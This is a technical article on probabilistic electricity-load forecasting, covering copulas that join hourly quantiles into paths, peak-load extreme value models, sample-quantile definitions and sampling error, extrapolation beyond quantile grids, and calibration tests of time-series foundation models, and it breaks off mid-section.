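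In the five paths, the median is 11 MW and the spread is 1 MW in every hour. The paths' largest deviations are 3, 4, 5, 1 and 1, so the 80th percentile is 4 and the 80% band runs from 7 to 15 MW. Four of the five paths stay inside it. The lower edge is 3 MW below the model's lowest prediction because this method makes the band symmetrical. A forecaster concerned only with shortages can use upward deviations alone and drop the lower edge. If the bound must be the same in every hour, it is a percentile of the paths' maximums, but a band can be narrower in hours with less spread.

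Without paths, the control room can divide the permitted 10% equally among the 24 hours and use the 99.58th percentile in each. This rule, known as the Bonferroni adjustment, guarantees at least 90% for the day however the hours depend on each other, provided that the hourly percentiles are right. It can be very wasteful if the hours move together, because the control room then uses the 99.58th percentile when the 90th would have been enough. The 99.58th percentile is also hard to obtain, since a quantile grid that stops at the 90th doesn't contain it and estimating it requires a great many samples.

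### What hourly distributions leave open

A more accurate model of each hour would not close this gap. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that hourly distributions, even perfect ones, cannot determine the probability of an event that depends on several hours together. The proof uses a copula, a function that describes how quantities combine, separately from how each one is distributed. For two hours with distributions F₁ and F₂, Sklar's theorem states that

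P(Y₁ ≤ y₁ and Y₂ ≤ y₂) = C(F₁(y₁), F₂(y₂)),

where C is the copula. An hourly forecast supplies F₁ and F₂ but leaves C open. Two extreme choices are

- C(u₁, u₂) = min(u₁, u₂), which pairs the highest values in one hour with the highest in the other;
- C(u₁, u₂) = max(u₁ + u₂ − 1, 0), which pairs the highest with the lowest.

Both copulas reproduce the hourly distributions exactly. When u₁ and u₂ are both 0.9, the chance that neither hour exceeds its 90th percentile is 90% with the first copula and 80% with the second. The chance that at least one hour does is therefore 10% or 20%, and the hourly forecasts give no reason to prefer either figure.

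Forecasters often assume that hours are independent, which is also a choice of copula and usually a poor one. When high-load hours tend to follow one another, this assumption overstates the chance that the load crosses a threshold at some point and, as Perez-Diaz and colleagues note, understates how long the load stays beyond it. It also understates the uncertainty in totals. If the load in each of 24 hours has a standard deviation of 5 MW, the standard deviation of the day's total is about 24 MWh under independence and 120 MWh under perfect dependence.

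Most time-series foundation models leave their users in this position. Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed 53 forecasting models published up to October 2025, including some precursors of the current type, and classified each by the richest output its developers proposed. Eleven return paths, 28 return a single number per step, seven return a fitted distribution per step, and seven return a set of quantiles. The count of 11 may be a little low, because the survey lists DeepAR under fitted distributions although its software draws paths one step at a time. But some developers are moving away from paths. Chronos's developers, for example, report that their newer quantile models are faster and more accurate.

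### Joining quantiles into paths with a copula

A user of such a model can add the missing dependence. The usual tool is a Gaussian copula, which borrows its pattern of dependence from the normal distribution but leaves each hour's distribution as the model forecast it. To build one path:

1. Draw one number per hour from a standard normal distribution, with a correlation of ρ between neighbouring hours, ρ² between hours two apart, and so on.
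2. Convert each number into a level between 0 and 1 with the bell-curve function Φ.
3. Read the forecast's quantile at that level for that hour.

If the draw for the invented grid's trough hour is −0.5, the level is 0.31 and the load is 52 MW. If the draw for the peak hour on the same path is 0.84, the level is 0.80 and the load is 112 MW. With ρ = 0.9, draws for neighbouring hours are strongly correlated, while draws 23 hours apart have a correlation of only 0.09. The user can repeat these steps to generate as many paths as needed, then take each path's maximum as before.

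The third step requires a quantile at every level, so the user must fill in the levels the grid omits. A straight line is usually good enough between two grid levels. The user has to assume a shape for the tail above the highest level, and a day's maximum often comes from that tail. One published rule adds the gap between the 80th and 90th percentiles again each time the probability of a higher value halves. That gap is 9 MW for the peak hour, so the 95th percentile would be 130 MW and the 99th about 151 MW, compared with a largest sample of 140 MW. A high percentile of the maximum can therefore depend as much on the assumed tail shape as on the model.

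*Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues, 2025) tests the copula method against autoregressive sampling, which needs about 140 model runs to produce ten paths over 14 days, while the copula needs one. The paper uses three models that predict many steps at once (TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt and TiRex) and four public collections of series (M1, M3, M4 and Tourism). The series range from hourly to yearly, with forecasts of 4 to 48 steps. For ρ, the paper uses each series' correlation between consecutive values.

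The copula paths captured the relationships between values at different steps as well as the autoregressive paths did, or better. They often had better distributions at individual steps too, particularly far ahead. Baron and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors, since an early mistake in an autoregressive path becomes an input for every later step. On the 4,227 daily series in M4, the copula method was 3.7 times as fast as the autoregressive one with Chronos-Bolt, 72.4 times with TiRex and 100.4 times with TimesFM.

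The speed advantage is convincing, but the accuracy result covers only three models, all built to predict many steps at once. It doesn't show that a copula would beat step-by-step sampling in a model designed to sample that way, such as Chronos-T5. The test also used only ten paths per series and did not score forecasts of the maximum.

Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) did score it, in *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*. They took forecasts from Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2 on 14 tasks, each with several related series. As in the three-hour example, they kept the samples at every step the same and changed only the pairing. One method linked steps over time, another linked the series to each other, and a third did both. A fourth, the Schaake shuffle, copied the order of high and low values from past stretches of the same data. The table gives the improvement over independent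 pairing with 100 paths.

| What the pairing links | Differences between steps | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Steps over time | 21.6% | 24.6% |
| Related series | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| Both | 21.6% | 26.1% |
| Copied from past data | 20.1% | 21.3% |

The highest value here is the maximum over all steps and all series of a task, after scaling, so it differs somewhat from one grid's daily peak. Linking both steps and series improved the score for this maximum on all 14 tasks, by 12% to 54%. The energy score, which measures overall path quality, changed by less than 3%, so a user comparing models on that measure alone could easily miss the difference. In a separate comparison with ten paths, the error score for the maximum was 1.82 when taking the highest of the medians, 1.55 with independent pairing, and 1.35 with pairing linked over time. Part of the gap between 1.82 and 1.55 arises because the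 highest median is a single number with no spread.

A precise estimate of ρ seems to matter little. Setting it to 0.9 for every series improved the score for differences between steps by 20.3%, compared with 21.5% when Choi and colleagues estimated it from each task's history. The improvement was 7.3% at 0.5 and 14.6% at 0.99. A control room without time to estimate ρ could start from 0.9 and lose little of the improvement, at least on data like these.

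However, estimating ρ from past values can overstate the dependence that the copula should represent, which is the dependence that remains after the forecast. Load rises every morning and falls every night, so consecutive hours are highly correlated even if the forecast's errors in those hours are unrelated. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that historical correlations are only a proxy for the remaining dependence. On one air-quality task, their combined method nearly doubled the error score for the overall average, though that task had only three test cases per model. Using past forecast errors avoids the problem. One of the four methods compared in *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) adds whole past error paths to the median forecast, so errors that occurred together stay together. The same study evaluates paths by their peak, steepest ramps, total energy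 and longest spell of high load, which is more useful to a grid operator than a general score.

Gaussian copulas also tend to understate how often several hours are extreme together. Perez-Diaz and colleagues suggest using a Student's t copula instead, or a vine copula, which builds up the dependence from pairs of hours. Jeschke, Faulwasser and Fried (2025) used vine copulas in *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting of Residential Loads* to describe how much the daily peaks of Australian households vary.

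### Forecasting the peak directly

A forecaster who needs only the daily peak can collect the highest load of each past day and train a model to forecast that series directly, without sampling paths. This requires no copula, because each past peak already reflects how the hours of that day combined. But the model has only one observation per day to train on, and the minimum and the total each need a separate model.

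Statisticians often fit peaks with the generalized extreme value distribution. If one takes the highest of many independent values from the same distribution, and the result settles into a stable shape as their number grows, it is this one. Its quantile at level τ is

Q(τ) = μ + (σ / ξ) × ((−ln τ)^(−ξ) − 1),

where μ sets the location, σ the spread and ξ the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes μ − σ ln(−ln τ). A negative ξ means that peaks have an upper limit, and a positive one means that very large peaks are relatively common. The next table uses μ = 105 MW and σ = 10 MW. Its last column is the level that a daily peak should exceed once in ten years.

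| Shape ξ | 90th percentile (MW) | 99.97th percentile (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 125 | 161 |
| 0 | 128 | 187 |
| 0.1 | 130 | 232 |

The shape hardly affects the 90th percentile, but it changes the once-in-ten-years peak by 71 MW. Estimates of the shape differ between kinds of load. *Extreme value distributions of peak loads for non-residential customer segments* (2025) finds that a positive shape fits business customers best, while a study of British national demand estimates a shape close to zero.

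*Prediction of the Conditional Probability Densities of Time Interval Extrema* (Yu and Tang, 2025) applies the distribution to daily peak demand at PJM, which runs the grid for 65 million people in the eastern United States. The method uses 50 decision trees to sort past days into groups of at least 30 with similar conditions, then fits the three parameters to the peaks in each group. The inputs are the calendar, the temperature forecast and PJM's own load forecast from the morning before. Yu and Tang trained the model on 2022 and 2023 data and tested it on 2024, when the expected peak missed the actual one by 2,814 MW on average, or 1.84% of the system's highest demand.

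For each hour of 2024, they then calculated the capacity needed to keep the risk of a shortage to one day in ten years. They cautiously treated every hour as though it were the peak, rather than modeling which hour the peak would fall in. Even so, the capacity over the year totaled 910,052 GWh, 38% less than PJM's 1,470,573 GWh.

That figure is weak evidence that PJM could safely commit 38% less. The larger number is the maximum output of the stations whose offers cleared the day-ahead market, and PJM's reserve rule also allows for station breakdowns, while Yu and Tang's percentile covers only demand. One test year is also too short to confirm a risk of one day in ten years. Yu and Tang had no other forecast of PJM's peaks to compare at the same risk level, because the one alternative they tried didn't produce a usable fit. Their study does show that the capacity needed for a fixed risk varies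 a good deal from day to day, so a reserve based on the annual peak is likely to be too large on days with low demand.

Researchers have compared direct forecasts with hourly ones, and neither is consistently more accurate. In *Daily peak electrical load forecasting with a multi-resolution approach*, Amara-Ouali, Fasiolo and colleagues (2021) forecast the daily peak of British demand from July 2015 to June 2016. The table gives their average percentage errors for a neural network and for an additive model, which sums separate effects of temperature, calendar and past load.

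| Method | Additive model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast each half-hour, then take the highest | 2.43% | 1.47% |
| Forecast the peak from daily data | 2.26% | 2.11% |
| Forecast the peak from half-hourly data | 1.42% | 1.56% |

The first method is biased low if the half-hourly forecasts are means, because the highest of several means can't exceed the mean of the maximum. In the five paths, the highest hourly mean is 11.8 MW and the mean of the maxima is 13.4 MW. For national demand the bias is probably small, since the neural network did well despite it. Detailed inputs helped the direct forecasts much more than the extreme value distribution did, which raised the additive model's error from 2.26% to 2.67% with daily data and from 1.42% to 1.52% with half-hourly data. This surprised Amara-Ouali and colleagues, but a day has only 48 half-hours, they are far from independent, and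 on a winter day only a few in the evening could be the peak.

The two approaches can also be combined. For each half-hour, Gilbert and colleagues mix the ordinary forecast with a forecast of the daily peak:

combined = (1 − w) × half-hourly distribution + w × peak distribution,

where w is the forecast probability that the peak falls in that half-hour. They tested this on 742 London households, grouped into an invented local network. On the grouped loads, their detailed half-hourly model was no better than a simple benchmark at the moments when the peaks occurred, while the combined forecast was about 10% better. They selected those moments afterwards, which favours any method that forecasts high, but the combined forecast was also at least as good as the detailed model over all half-hours. The result is still a distribution for each half-hour, so anyone who needs a percentile of the day's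 maximum should take it from the peak forecast itself.

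## Reading a percentile from a limited number of samples

Like an hourly percentile, a percentile of the day's maximum is read from a sorted list with one value per sample path. With only twenty samples, the 95th percentile of the peak-hour load can be anywhere from 128 to 139 MW, depending on the software. Another twenty samples from the same model would probably shift it by several more megawatts. Models that output quantiles directly have neither problem, but many stop at the 90th percentile, and some software returns the 90th when a user asks for the 99th.

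### Nine definitions of a sample quantile

The 95th percentile of the peak-hour samples, found by counting, is the nineteenth sample, 128 MW. Counting is only one of nine definitions of a sample quantile that Hyndman and Fan (1996), in *Sample Quantiles in Statistical Packages*, found in common software. They also noted that a single package often uses one definition for a requested quantile and another for a boxplot. Three of the nine definitions use rounding and six use interpolation, according to SAS's *Sample quantiles* (2017).

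Two of the interpolating definitions are especially common. For n samples, they place the τ-quantile at these positions in the sorted list:

- 1 + τ(n − 1), the default in R, NumPy and SciPy;
- τ(n + 1), the definition in Minitab and SPSS.

With twenty samples and τ = 0.95, the positions are 19.05 and 19.95. The nineteenth sample is 128 MW and the twentieth is 140 MW, so interpolating between them gives 128 + 0.05 × 12 = 128.6 MW and 128 + 0.95 × 12 = 139.4 MW. The table shows the results for all nine definitions, whose numbers and uses come from the R Project's *Sample Quantiles*.

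| Definition | Position | 95th percentile (MW) | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 128 | Counting, as in the earlier examples |
| 2 | Midway between 19 and 20 | 134 | SAS default |
| 3 | 19 | 128 | SAS default until about 2010 |
| 4 | 19 | 128 | – |
| 5 | 19.5 | 134 | Popular among hydrologists |
| 6 | 19.95 | 139.4 | Minitab, SPSS |
| 7 | 19.05 | 128.6 | Default in R, NumPy and SciPy |
| 8 | 19.65 | 135.8 | Hyndman and Fan's recommendation |
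| 9 | 19.61 | 135.4 | Suited to normal distributions |

At the median, the nine results differ by at most 0.5 MW, because the tenth and eleventh samples are only 1 MW apart.

The definitions differ because the share of the model's distribution below a given sample is random. For the largest of twenty samples, that share is 95.2% on average, its median is 96.6%, and its most likely value is 100%. Definition 6 uses the average, definition 8 approximately the median, and definition 7 the most likely value. *Defining Sample Quantiles by the True Rank Probability* (Makkonen and Pajari, 2014) argues that there is nothing to debate because the probabilities attached to ranked samples are known exactly.

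Their point matters for a control room with only 20 samples. If the model draws a twenty-first value, it is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the sorted list. It therefore has a 2/21 (9.5%) chance of exceeding the nineteenth of the original samples and a 1/21 (4.8%) chance of exceeding the largest. A control room that prepares for the nineteenth sample, 128 MW, should expect a shortage on about 9.5% of evenings rather than 5%, even if the model is perfect.

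The average cost over the samples can't determine which definition to use. If a missing megawatt costs 19 times as much as a spare one, every forecast from 128 to 140 MW has the same average cost of 34.95. When the aim is to hold shortages to a given frequency, definition 6 is the better choice for a high percentile, although it then relies almost entirely on the largest sample. Drawing more samples is better still. With 1,000, all nine definitions put the 95th percentile between the 950th and 951st samples, so the choice of definition hardly matters.

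### The standard error of a percentile

Suppose q is the true τ-quantile of the model's distribution. In a set of n independent samples, the share at or below q will usually differ a little from τ, with a standard deviation of √(τ(1 − τ)/n). Dividing by the probability density at q, written f(q), converts that share into megawatts:

standard error ≈ √(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f(q).

Estimates of high percentiles have large errors because the density is low in the tail. Samples there are far apart, so being off by one place in the list means being off by many megawatts. The table gives the formula's results for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

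| Percentile | 20 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.28σ | 0.13σ | 0.04σ |
| 80th | 0.32σ | 0.14σ | 0.05σ |
| 90th | 0.38σ | 0.17σ | 0.05σ |
| 95th | 0.47σ (rough) | 0.21σ | 0.07σ |
| 99th | – | 0.37σ | 0.12σ |

The standard deviation of the peak-hour samples is 12.7 MW, so the standard error with twenty samples is about 3.5 MW at the median and 6 MW at the 95th percentile. The second figure is only a rough guide because the formula assumes many samples on both sides of the quantile, and here only one lies above it. The choice of percentile definition alone changes the 95th percentile by 11 MW, almost twice the estimated standard error.

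Roy, Laprise and Gachon (2016), in *Sampling errors of quantile estimations from finite samples of data*, checked such errors by simulation, drawing 15,000 sets of samples at each size from 10 to 8,000. For a normal distribution, the simulated errors are within about 2% of the formula's values at the 95th and 99th percentiles. The simulated errors followed the expected pattern only from about 55 samples for the 99th percentile and 550 for the 99.9th.

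For a lopsided distribution with a long upper tail and the same standard deviation, the error at the 95th percentile was about twice as large as for the normal distribution, so matching the normal distribution's precision would take about four times as many samples. At the 5th percentile, the error was about a ninth as large as for the normal distribution. The peak-hour load is lopsided in the same direction, so the figures for the normal distribution are probably too optimistic for the load's high percentiles.

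The formula requires the density, which a user rarely knows. The user can instead split 1,000 samples at random into ten groups of 100 and read the percentile from each group. The standard deviation of the ten results estimates the error with 100 samples, and dividing it by √10 gives an estimate of the error with all 1,000.

### How many samples to draw

Precision is worth paying for only if it improves the decision, and the average cost changes little near its minimum. With proportional costs, reporting a number that is e megawatts from the best one adds about (cu + co) × f(q) × e²/2 to the expected cost. For a normal distribution, the minimum cost itself is (cu + co) × f(q) × σ². The relative increase is therefore

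extra cost ≈ e² / (2σ²).

With 100 samples, sampling error raises the average cost of forecast errors by about 1% at the 80th percentile, 2% at the 95th (where the standard error is 0.21σ) and 7% at the 99th. With 20 samples, it raises the average cost by about 5% at the 80th percentile and 11% at the 95th.

A reasonable rule is to draw at least 100 samples, and enough for about ten to lie beyond the percentile. That means 100 samples for the 10th to 90th percentiles, 200 for the 5th or 95th, and 1,000 for the 1st or 99th. For a normal distribution, the extra cost is then at most about 1.5%. The chance of a shortage is less certain. *PathFM* (Yao, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the relative standard error of a probability p estimated from m samples as √((1 − p)/(mp)), which is about 31% with ten samples beyond the percentile. A stated 5% risk of a shortage could easily be 3.5% or 6.5%.

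A high percentile also requires a minimum number of samples. A new draw exceeds the largest of n samples with probability 1/(n + 1), and none of the nine definitions returns a value above that sample. Twenty samples therefore can't represent anything much beyond the 95th percentile, and reaching the 99th takes at least 99. This minimum equals the ratio of the two costs. For example, the 99th percentile is the right one to report when a missing megawatt costs 99 times as much as a spare one.

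For a percentile of the day's maximum, the sample size is the number of paths. A hundred paths contain 2,400 hourly values but only 100 daily maximums.

Some models can reach similar accuracy with fewer samples. PathFM, a foundation model that Yao and colleagues developed at Amazon, turns random noise into complete paths. The researchers divided the noise distribution into equally probable bins and used the midpoint of each bin once at every step, in random order, instead of drawing the noise independently. Across 100 benchmark tasks, 32 paths generated this way gave almost the same accuracy at individual steps as 256 independent ones.

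### Sampling error and model error

More samples bring the estimate closer to the model's own percentile, but that percentile may be wrong. For an average over samples, Yao and colleagues split the expected squared error into the model's squared error and a sampling variance inversely proportional to the number of samples. Roughly the same split applies to a percentile.

Suppose the model's 95th percentile for the peak hour is 128 MW, but the true one is 135 MW because the model underestimates the effect of cold weather. If the forecast's standard deviation is 12.7 MW, the typical total error is about 9.2 MW with 20 samples, 7.5 MW with 100 and 7.0 MW with 10,000. Beyond 100 samples, nearly all the error comes from the model, and extra samples only make the estimate more consistently close to 128 MW. Even with 512 independent paths, the 90% range from PathFM's larger version covered only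 86.5% of outcomes.

### Quantile grids

A model that outputs quantiles directly still has model error, but it has no sampling error, so running it again on the same data gives the same percentile. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model from the software company Datadog. The first Toto drew samples from a fitted mixture of Student's t distributions, which became numerically unstable as the developers built larger versions. Toto 2.0 instead outputs quantiles at nine levels, from 0.1 to 0.9, and is trained to minimize the average pinball loss over them.

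Google's TimesFM-3 has the same nine levels, so the widest range it can give is 80%, as *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) points out. Chronos-2 has 21 levels, including 0.01 and 0.99. A nine-level grid covers cases where a missing unit costs between 1/9 and 9 times as much as a spare one. Chronos-2 extends this to between 1/99 and 99 times as much.

Software usually estimates a percentile between two grid points by drawing a straight line between them. If the 80th percentile is 112 MW and the 90th is 121 MW, the line gives 116.5 MW for the 85th. A coarser grid makes the estimate less exact. With only the 75th and 90th percentiles, 109 and 121 MW, the line gives 113 MW for the 80th, 1 MW more than the value taken from the samples.

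Another problem is quantile crossing, in which a higher level gets a lower value. A model might give 110 MW for the 70th percentile and 108 MW for the 80th, although a distribution's 80th percentile cannot be below its 70th. Crossing happens because many models estimate each level separately. Ebrahim and colleagues tested TimesFM-3 on nine types of simulated series. Quantiles crossed at 32% to 46% of steps on sporadic demand, where about 70% of the values were zero, and almost never on the other eight types. A likely reason is that most of the nine quantiles of sporadic demand are truly zero, so tiny errors can reverse their order.

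The usual remedy is to sort the values, which Khwaja and colleagues do whenever Toto 2.0 makes a forecast. Sorting never increases the total pinball loss over the grid. For a forecast x at level τ and an outcome y, the loss is τ × (y − x), plus x − y if the forecast is too high. Sorting doesn't change the sum of the x − y terms, and it lowers the sum of the τ × (y − x) terms by matching larger forecasts with higher levels. In the example above, swapping 110 and 108 MW lowers the total loss by 0.2 whatever the load is. But sorting doesn't make the two values accurate, and a user who sees large crossings should be wary of the grid.

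### Requests beyond the grid

*t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, September 2026), a report on a family of foundation models from The Forecasting Company, provides the most direct evidence on what happens outside a grid of quantile levels. The first model, t0-alpha, predicts the 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 quantiles. These can't cross, because the model predicts the lowest quantile and then adds a positive amount for each higher one.

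The accompanying software accepts any percentile. It interpolates between grid points but returns the outermost value for percentiles beyond the grid, so a user who asks for the 99th percentile gets the 90th. The researchers measured the consequences on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark with 97 forecasting tasks, by counting how often outcomes fell below the requested percentile.

| Requested percentile | Outcomes below it, released software | Outcomes below it, exponential tails |
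|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10.9% | 1.6% |
| 2nd | 10.9% | 2.5% |
| 5th | 10.9% | 5.4% |
| 95th | 89.3% | 94.8% |
| 98th | 89.3% | 97.5% |
| 99th | 89.3% | 98.4% |

A control room that used the released software to limit the risk of a shortage to 1% would have faced a risk of nearly 11%. But the percentiles within the grid were accurate. At each of the eleven levels tested, the share of outcomes below the forecast was within 1.4 percentage points of the stated level, and the six interpolated levels were as accurate as the five that the model outputs.

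The last column shows a repair that needs no retraining. It assumes that beyond the grid, the probability of a still higher value falls exponentially, and it fits the rate to the two outermost levels on that side. For t0-alpha's upper tail, this gives

Q(τ) = Q(0.9) + (Q(0.9) − Q(0.75)) × ln(0.1 / (1 − τ)) / ln(2.5).

The number 2.5 is the ratio of the two tail probabilities, 0.25 and 0.1. If the 75th and 90th percentiles are 109 and 121 MW, the formula gives 130 MW for the 95th and 151 MW for the 99th. The released software would return 121 MW for both. If the grid ends with the 80th and 90th percentiles, the ratio is 2, and the formula becomes the halving rule that forecasters use when they join quantiles into paths.

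The repair also reduced the pinball loss, adjusted for the size of the series, from 0.110 to 0.064 at the 1st percentile and from 0.164 to 0.088 at the 99th. No extrapolated value crossed a grid value. Outcomes above the repaired 99th percentile were still 1.6 times as common as they should have been. Meyer and colleagues expect that training the model to set the tail's rate would remove most of this excess.

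On a subset of twelve tasks, they compared t0-alpha with three other models, which answer requests for extreme levels in different ways.

| Model | Source of extreme percentiles | Below the 1st | Below the 5th | Below the 95th | Below the 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0-alpha, released | Outermost of 5 levels | 9.1% | 9.1% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| TiRex | Outermost of 9 levels | 9.9% | 9.9% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
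| t0-alpha, repaired | Exponential tails | 0.8% | 3.8% | 93.7% | 97.6% |
| Chronos-2 | 21 levels | 0.9% | 7.2% | 94.7% | 98.4% |
| Toto, first version | 256 samples | 1.3% | 4.8% | 93.0% | 97.6% |

Exponential tails did about as well as extreme levels that a model had learned or percentiles read from samples. Drawing Toto's samples took roughly two hours on these tasks, while exponential tails only require applying a formula to numbers the model already outputs. A model with accurate tails can still be inaccurate in the middle of its forecast. For example, Chronos-2 placed its extreme levels well, but its range from the 10th to the 90th percentile contained only 74.4% of outcomes instead of the expected 80%.

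These are averages over many kinds of series, and an exponential tail can be badly wrong for a particular one. The same report includes an independent test by the company Macrocosm on hourly Texas electricity prices from January 2024 to May 2026. The two t0 models' 80% ranges contained only 74% to 75% of prices and missed the extreme spikes. A tail fitted to the edge of such a range starts at the wrong value, and the values inside the grid don't indicate how high a spike can go.

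Whether extrapolation helps also depends on how the user combines the forecast steps into paths. Yao and colleagues built paths from TimesFM-3's quantiles and scored them on their totals, maximums and other features. A score of 0 matches a simple seasonal forecast, and higher is better. Replacing flat tails with exponential ones raised the score from 0.529 to 0.537 when they linked the steps over time, but lowered it from 0.487 to 0.462 when they treated the steps as independent, probably because almost every long path then included an extreme value.

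### When the cost-optimal level is outside the grid

A user can check how a package handles such levels by requesting the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of one forecast. If all three are the same, the package is returning the value at the edge of the grid.

How much this matters depends on the cost ratio. On the invented grid, a control room with a ratio of 19 needs the 95th percentile. If it gets the 90th instead, 121 MW, its average cost over the twenty samples is 41.95, which is 20% more than the minimum of 34.95. With a ratio of 99, the average cost at 121 MW is 145.95, more than four times the minimum.

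The best remedy is a model whose output includes the required level. Chronos-2 and t0-beta, the larger successor to t0-alpha, both output 21 levels from 0.01 to 0.99, which cover any cost ratio up to 99. A model that draws samples also works if the control room can draw 200 for the 95th percentile or 1,000 for the 99th.

If the control room has to keep its present model, it should extrapolate with an exponential tail instead of accepting the outermost value. For a ratio of 19, the extrapolated 130 MW gives the minimum average cost, 34.95. For a ratio of 99, the extrapolated 151 MW gives an average cost of 45.95, which is 31% above the minimum on these samples but far below the cost of stopping at 121 MW. None of the twenty samples is above 140 MW, so they can't show whether the last 11 MW are wasted.

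Extrapolating from the 90th to the 95th percentile lowers the probability of a higher load only from 10% to 5%, and past outcomes can soon reveal a serious error. Going to the 99th lowers it to 1%, so the result depends much more on the assumed shape of the tail and takes far longer to check. In that case, the control room should compare the result with the highest loads on record and with any physical limit on demand. For a once-in-ten-years peak, two points near the edge of a percentile grid are not enough, and a model fitted to past peaks is a better starting point.

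If none of this is possible, the control room can still use the 90th percentile, as long as it labels the number as the 90th percentile and not as the level it asked for.

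## Checking that a percentile covers what it promises

Even a correctly labelled 80th percentile can be wrong. Suppose the control room finds that load stayed at or below the model's stated 80th percentile on only 70% of past evenings. It has been preparing for numbers like 112 MW, believing this left a 20% chance of a shortage, but the real chance is about 30%. A missing megawatt costs the control room 4 times as much as a spare one, so preparing one more would save 4 × 0.30 = 1.20 on average and cost 1 × 0.70 = 0.70. The control room has therefore been preparing too few megawatts. It is in effect using the 70th percentile, which would be right if a missing megawatt cost only 2.3 times as much as a spare one.

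The cost formula gives the probability with which the outcome should fall at or below the reported number. It doesn't test whether the model's stated probabilities are accurate. If loads follow a normal distribution, reporting the 70th percentile when the 80th is optimal raises the average cost of errors by about 5%. The same ten-point error raises the cost more at higher percentiles. For a control room where under-forecasting costs 19 times as much as over-forecasting, using a stated 95th percentile that covers only 85% of outcomes raises the average cost by about 26%.

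A forecast is calibrated when the share of outcomes at or below each reported percentile matches that percentile's level. Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) describe the practical benefit in *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*. A retailer who always stocks up to a calibrated 95th percentile of weekly demand will run out in at most 5% of weeks, whatever model produced the forecast.

### Counting past outcomes

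The basic check needs only a record of past forecasts and what happened:

1. Collect the stated percentiles as the model issued them, before the outcomes were known, and put each outcome next to its forecast.
2. Count the share of outcomes at or below the stated percentile.
3. Compare that share with the stated level τ, allowing a margin of about 2 × √(τ(1 − τ)/n) for n cases.
4. Repeat the count for each hour of the day, for each forecast distance, and for low, middling and high predicted values.

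| Past cases | Margin for an 80th percentile | Margin for a 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±18 points | ±10 points (rough) |
| 100 | ±8 points | ±4.4 points |
| 365 | ±4.2 points | ±2.3 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | ±1.4 points |

If outcomes were at or below the stated 80th percentile on 70 of 100 evenings, the forecast is probably wrong, because a correct one would do that badly only about 1% of the time. At 14 of 20 evenings, the share is the same, but a correct forecast would do that badly about one time in five. These probabilities assume that the cases are independent. The 24 hours of one cold day are not, so a year of hourly forecasts contains far fewer than 8,760 independent cases. It is safer to count one hour per day, or to estimate the margin of error by resampling whole days or weeks.

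Each percentile should have its own count of the outcomes that fall below it. Meyer and colleagues point out that a range can have the right coverage even when both its ends are too high or both are too low. If 15% of outcomes fall below the stated 10th percentile and 95% below the stated 90th, both percentiles are too high, but the range between them still contains 80% of outcomes.

The count needs a small change when the same value occurs often. At night, for example, solar output is zero and so is every percentile of a perfect forecast, so all outcomes are at or below even the 10th percentile. For such quantities, the stated level should lie between the share of outcomes strictly below the percentile and the share at or below it.

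Good coverage doesn't make a forecast useful. A control room that reported the 80th percentile of all past evenings, every evening, would pass the overall count but learn nothing specific about tomorrow. The pinball loss detects this problem, but it can't replace the count because it mixes calibration with accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that on one set of blood-glucose series, a version of the pinball loss wrongly ranked ARIMA, a classical statistical model, as the best calibrated.

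### Grouping by forecast

Step 4 matters because an acceptable overall share can hide large errors. The small foundation model in *TinyCast* (2026) has an 80% range that contains 68% of outcomes overall, but 83% for short forecasts, 67% for medium ones and 60% for long ones, so a user's risk depends heavily on how far ahead they plan. With 24 hours to check, about one will fall outside the margin by luck, so a single odd hour is a reason to collect more data before changing anything.

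The third grouping is easy to get wrong. People tend to examine a forecast after something extreme has happened, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) warns that if forecasts are evaluated only after catastrophes, always predicting a catastrophe becomes a good strategy. Suppose the model returns the same twenty peak-hour samples every evening, and they exactly match the true distribution of load. If the evaluator checks only evenings when load exceeds 115 MW, the 80th percentile of 112 MW will fail every time, even though the forecast is correct.

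Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, makes the same argument for supermarket sales. Every product that sold nothing on a given day was over-forecast, since a forecast of average sales is always above zero. He recommends grouping cases by what the model predicted. The control room would sort its past evenings by the stated 80th percentile in megawatts, split them into fifths, and calculate the share of evenings in each fifth when the outcome was at or below that evening's stated percentile. With a year of evenings, each fifth has 73 cases and a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious fault.

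Published figures for "coverage at peaks" often group forecasts by outcome. *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested four-day forecasts for 200 German feeders, the local lines that each supply a few dozen homes. On a typical feeder, the 90% range covered 62% of outcomes for Chronos-Bolt, 90% for Chronos-2 and 93% for TabPFN-TS. At times when consumption actually peaked, the shares were 43%, 79% and 81%. Chronos-Bolt's overall figure already shows that its ranges are clearly too narrow. For the other two models, even a perfect forecast would lose some coverage at observed peaks.

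### Fourteen foundation models

The most thorough test so far is *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, from November 2026. It tests 14 foundation models as they come, without fine-tuning them on the test data, on 55 dataset configurations from the GIFT-Eval benchmark. The data include energy, traffic, weather, health and sales, at a wide range of sampling frequencies. For each model, the researchers checked the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 with three measures of error:

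- The pooled error combines all forecast steps, finds the share of outcomes at or below each stated quantile, and averages the distance from the stated level.
- The per-step error does this for each forecast step separately, then averages the distances.
- The value-conditioned error goes further and compares forecasts only with others at the same step that had similar predicted values.

Suppose a stated 80th percentile has the following coverage over two hours, with equally many low and high predictions.

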